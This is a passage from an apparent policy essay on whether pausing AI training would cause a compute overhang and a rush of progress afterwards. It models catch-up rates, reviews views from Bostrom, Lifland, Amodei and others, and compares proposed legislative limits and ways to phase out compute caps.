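These numbers are less alarming than they look because ordinary progress is also very fast. With software improving tenfold a year, a 220-fold jump is about 1.4 years of normal growth, so a developer that made it would recover 68% of a two-year delay on the day the halt ended. The share would be 10% if only chips had improved, and it is necessarily 100% in the last row, where only training had stopped. If the rates stay constant, a longer halt produces a larger jump but doesn't change these shares.

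The table also shows that chips alone can't produce a large overhang. A reader of the 2023 essay *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argued otherwise, with a 64-fold gain from chips over a three-year pause, a 64-fold gain from algorithms and an eightfold rise in spending, or about 32,000 times in total. At Epoch AI's rate, three years of better chips give only a 3.3-fold gain. The total could still reach 32,000 times or more if software improves quickly, but nearly all of it would come from software and spending, which depend more on what AI companies do during the pause.

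### How far to trust the calculation

The chip figure is the firmest of the three. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, Nvidia's GB300 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, which also works out at about 1.5 times a year. But the gains are uneven. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of chips, so a short halt might coincide with a whole generation's gain or none of it.

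The software figure depends on what researchers could still do during a halt. They could clean and improve training data, which Anson Ho thinks explains much of past progress. Other gains seem to appear only in large runs. In one experiment Ho describes, the Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in a small run and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. The experiment used tiny models by current standards, so the result may not apply to modern ones. If it does, a halt would stop part of the software progress, and the 2× column would be more realistic than the 10× one. Researchers would also struggle to tell which new ideas work, since many that look good in small tests fail in big ones.

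Spending might be the slowest to catch up. If the budget for a training run grew 3.5 times a year, it would be about 12 times larger after two years, but a company can spend that much only if it has the data centres to run the chips. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. If companies stopped building during the halt, they would need about two more years to reach the last row of the table.

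AI companies might well keep building data centres during a halt, because customers would go on using existing models. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 and that its annual spending is growing fourfold. The industry's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times in a year. When the halt ended, companies could move some of the chips that run existing models to training. However, these figures don't show how much of the investment depends on investors expecting better models, and they might finance far fewer data centres if they expected the halt to last.

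### Would companies catch up?

AI progress might only partly catch up after a pause, because a pause reduces demand for everything that goes into better models. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* lists hardware research, chip production, engineering tools and new recruits. Some steps also have to happen in order, so a company that restarts can't take them all at once. The essay cites the chip shortage of 2023 as evidence that manufacturers expand cautiously even in a boom, and would be more cautious if their largest customers cut back.

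Several readers disagreed. One said the shortage came from Nvidia's near-monopoly and physical limits on building factories, so supply could keep growing during a pause. Another said governments would probably restrict only the largest training runs and leave other research alone, so most of the overhang would remain. Their objection seems right for a short halt, given how much companies now spend on running models. It is weaker for a halt of five or ten years, because investors and students would have time to leave.

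Progress might also resume no faster than before, or more slowly. Stein-Perlman points to feedback loops that a halt would interrupt. New models bring in revenue, attract investment and researchers, and generate data for their successors. Developers also learn by doing, so a very large training run goes better if the company completed one a tenth of the size a year earlier. History offers some support for this view. Jeffrey Heninger's study for AI Impacts found no clear case of an overhang in another technology, but few of the technologies he examined had an input improving as quickly as AI software.

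AI's growing role in AI research makes the past a poorer guide, because technologies such as the jet engine can't help to design their successors. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's coding agent Codex added code representing a very large amount of work on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. This suggests that AI is speeding up some programming, though the figure covers a single project. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, calls talk of self-improving AI a "hype train" in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

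If AI does much of the research, a halt in training would slow software progress by holding AI researchers at their current ability, but it would also free training chips to run many more copies of them. The extra copies may not help much. An Epoch AI report of July 2026 argues that the difficulty of dividing work among millions of AI researchers and recombining it could cap progress. Companies would also need compute to test the researchers' ideas. When training resumed, each better model would be a better researcher, so progress could accelerate after the first jump. Without the halt, this acceleration would probably have happened earlier.

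### Is a pause followed by a rush worse than steady progress?

Even partial catch-up has a cost. Safety researchers learn from the models they study, and a jump skips some of the models they would have had. Suppose they learn at a rate of 1 a year while models improve normally and at a rate of w a year during a halt, when they have only the existing models. A halt of T years gives them wT of extra learning. If companies recover a share f of the delay as soon as the halt ends, researchers lose fT of the learning they would have done during ordinary progress. The halt therefore leaves them better prepared if

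w > f.

If only chips had improved, f would be 0.10, and a halt would help even if researchers learned very little from existing models. If software had also improved tenfold a year, f would be 0.68, and for a halt to help, researchers would have to learn at least two thirds as much in a year from existing models as from improving ones. With full catch-up, they would have to learn more from existing models than from improving ones.

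The rule changes if dangerous AI is fewer years away than the jump covers. Suppose it is one year away and a two-year halt ends in full catch-up. The halt gives researchers two years instead of one, so it helps if w is more than a half. This is the first argument in *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, which says that a pause buys time whenever dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived before the pause ended. But the first model after the halt would then pass the danger point in a single step, and nobody would have studied a model close to that point.

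Stein-Perlman thinks time is worth more in that last stretch, when researchers have powerful models and a clearer idea of what dangerous ones look like. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, builds this idea into a model of when to launch AI that far surpasses people. He assumes that safety work advances at a moderate rate until companies have artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental tasks. It then advances very quickly for weeks or months, because researchers can test the real system. Progress stays fast for about another year, is moderate for several more years, and then becomes very slow.

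With these assumptions, the best policy in many of Bostrom's scenarios is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before deploying it. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the terms used above, w is low for a halt today and high for a halt just after AGI. The later pause would also limit release rather than training.

Bostrom's result depends heavily on its assumptions. The pattern of safety progress is a plausible guess that nobody has measured. The model also counts only people alive today, who have a strong reason to hurry. Bostrom assumes they would live about another 40 years without the technology and 1,400 with it, so an immediate launch raises their life expectancy even if the risk of killing everyone is 97%. Anyone who also cares about future generations should be willing to wait longer. Bostrom lists an overhang among more than a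 dozen ways a pause could backfire, but he doesn't estimate how likely or how large it would be.

Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible because he thinks learning to make superhuman AI safe will take many years, even with AI's help. If so, a halt of a year or two would matter mainly because it might make an international agreement possible. He wants that agreement because he thinks the American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown that safety requires.

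### If use spreads slowly anyway

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University think the pace of change depends much less on what AI companies can build than on how quickly organisations adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises, they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change their procedures, rules and jobs to use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

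In their account, developers also need feedback from real use to improve their products. A limit on release would therefore slow invention as well as sales, and the unreleased models would be less useful than they looked. When the limit ended, the models would spread at the ordinary rate, much as GM canola did in Australia.

This is probably right for hospitals, courts and other places where mistakes have serious consequences. It is less convincing for software, where companies can test a model's work quickly and cheaply. The 2024 figures are also old for such a fast-moving technology, and growth in the capacity to run agents suggests that use has since become much heavier. Second Thoughts adds that AI might adapt itself to a job, whereas people had to redesign jobs around earlier technologies.

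Slow adoption would also do little to reduce the dangers that worry people like Lifland, because a company can use a new model to improve the next one without any outside customers. It would, however, give society time to adapt to AI in offices and schools.

### How the proposed limits would end

The bills before Congress differ in how their restrictions would end. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, the pause on advanced AI would last until a new federal agency is running and has set clear rules for reviewing models. Companies would then face reviews instead of a pause, so the agency could allow small advances before large ones. The bill's ban on superintelligence has no end date.

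The data-centre moratorium would last until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that explicitly lifted it, according to WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*. It could end suddenly, but construction times would spread the effect of lifting it over at least two years.

Three members of the House of Representatives, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November. It includes emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, according to Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). Under such a limit, companies would keep advancing at the permitted speed, but the gap between their actual and possible progress would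 widen every year. The longer the limit lasted, the bigger the jump would be if a court or a later Congress removed it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable but wants a legal speed limit. He proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Delays this short carry little risk of an overhang, but they also gain very little time. Effective compute grows about 1.6-fold in six weeks if software improves 10-fold a year, and about 1.9-fold if software improves 50-fold.

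Limits can end suddenly without anyone planning it. Stein-Perlman mentions several possible causes, including a government failing to renew a limit before it expires, a court ruling, and alarm at a rival country's progress. Companies may also move abroad. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said he would support a pause if other countries and companies paused too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

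Better software can also weaken a compute limit while it is still in force. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a high estimate, in which the compute needed to match an existing model's capabilities falls 60-fold a year. At that rate, after two years a developer could match today's best models with about 1/3,600 of the compute, far below any threshold based on today's training runs. Bostrom describes an extreme case, in which a pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware and governments can no longer control them.

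### Ending limits in steps

A gradual end could prevent most of the rush, and it is easier to arrange after a cap on the size of training runs than after a complete halt. Under a cap, companies keep training models at the permitted size, so they use their software gains as they make them. If a cap held compute at its current level for two years while software improved tenfold each year, progress would continue at 58% of its normal pace, and developers would end up about 0.84 years behind instead of two. Lifting the cap would then give them 27 times as much compute, whereas ending a full halt would increase effective compute 2,700-fold.

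The table shows four ways to end such a cap, assuming that companies kept buying chips and can use all the compute they are allowed.

| How the cap ends | Pace of progress over the next two years | Years behind the old trend after two years |
|---|---|---|
| The government removes it at once | a jump worth 0.84 years, then normal | 0 |
| It rises 27 times a year | 1.4 times normal | 0 |
| It rises 5.2 times a year, the normal growth of compute | normal | 0.84 |
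| It rises 2.5 times a year | 0.8 times normal | 1.2 |

The government then largely decides how much of the delay companies recover. Raising the cap at the normal rate leaves the delay the same length, while raising it faster lets companies catch up without a sudden jump. This would be harder than the table makes it look, because the government would have to keep raising the cap on schedule while companies with idle chips pressed for a higher one.

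Compute caps work less well after a full halt. Two years of unused software gains would give the first new model 100 times the effective compute, even if the government kept the cap on actual compute the same. To prevent that jump, the government would have to start the cap at a hundredth of its old level or limit capabilities directly. Lifland and colleagues recommend measuring capabilities and adjusting the limits to match.

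One proposal begins with a short pause as a stopgap. Companies would then have to spend, for example, at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for everything else. This limit would loosen by itself as compute grew. If a company's total compute grew 2.5 times a year, 5% of it would equal all its present compute after a little more than three years. Alternatively, companies could use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier to automate AI research. The last stage would replace both rules with a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month, which independent assessors would estimate.

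If companies were told in advance when each step in lifting the limit was coming, they would have more reason to buy chips and prepare large training runs, just as a manufacturer builds up stock before a ban ends. That would increase the overhang. But they would also have less reason to fight the limit in court or move abroad, either of which could end it all at once.
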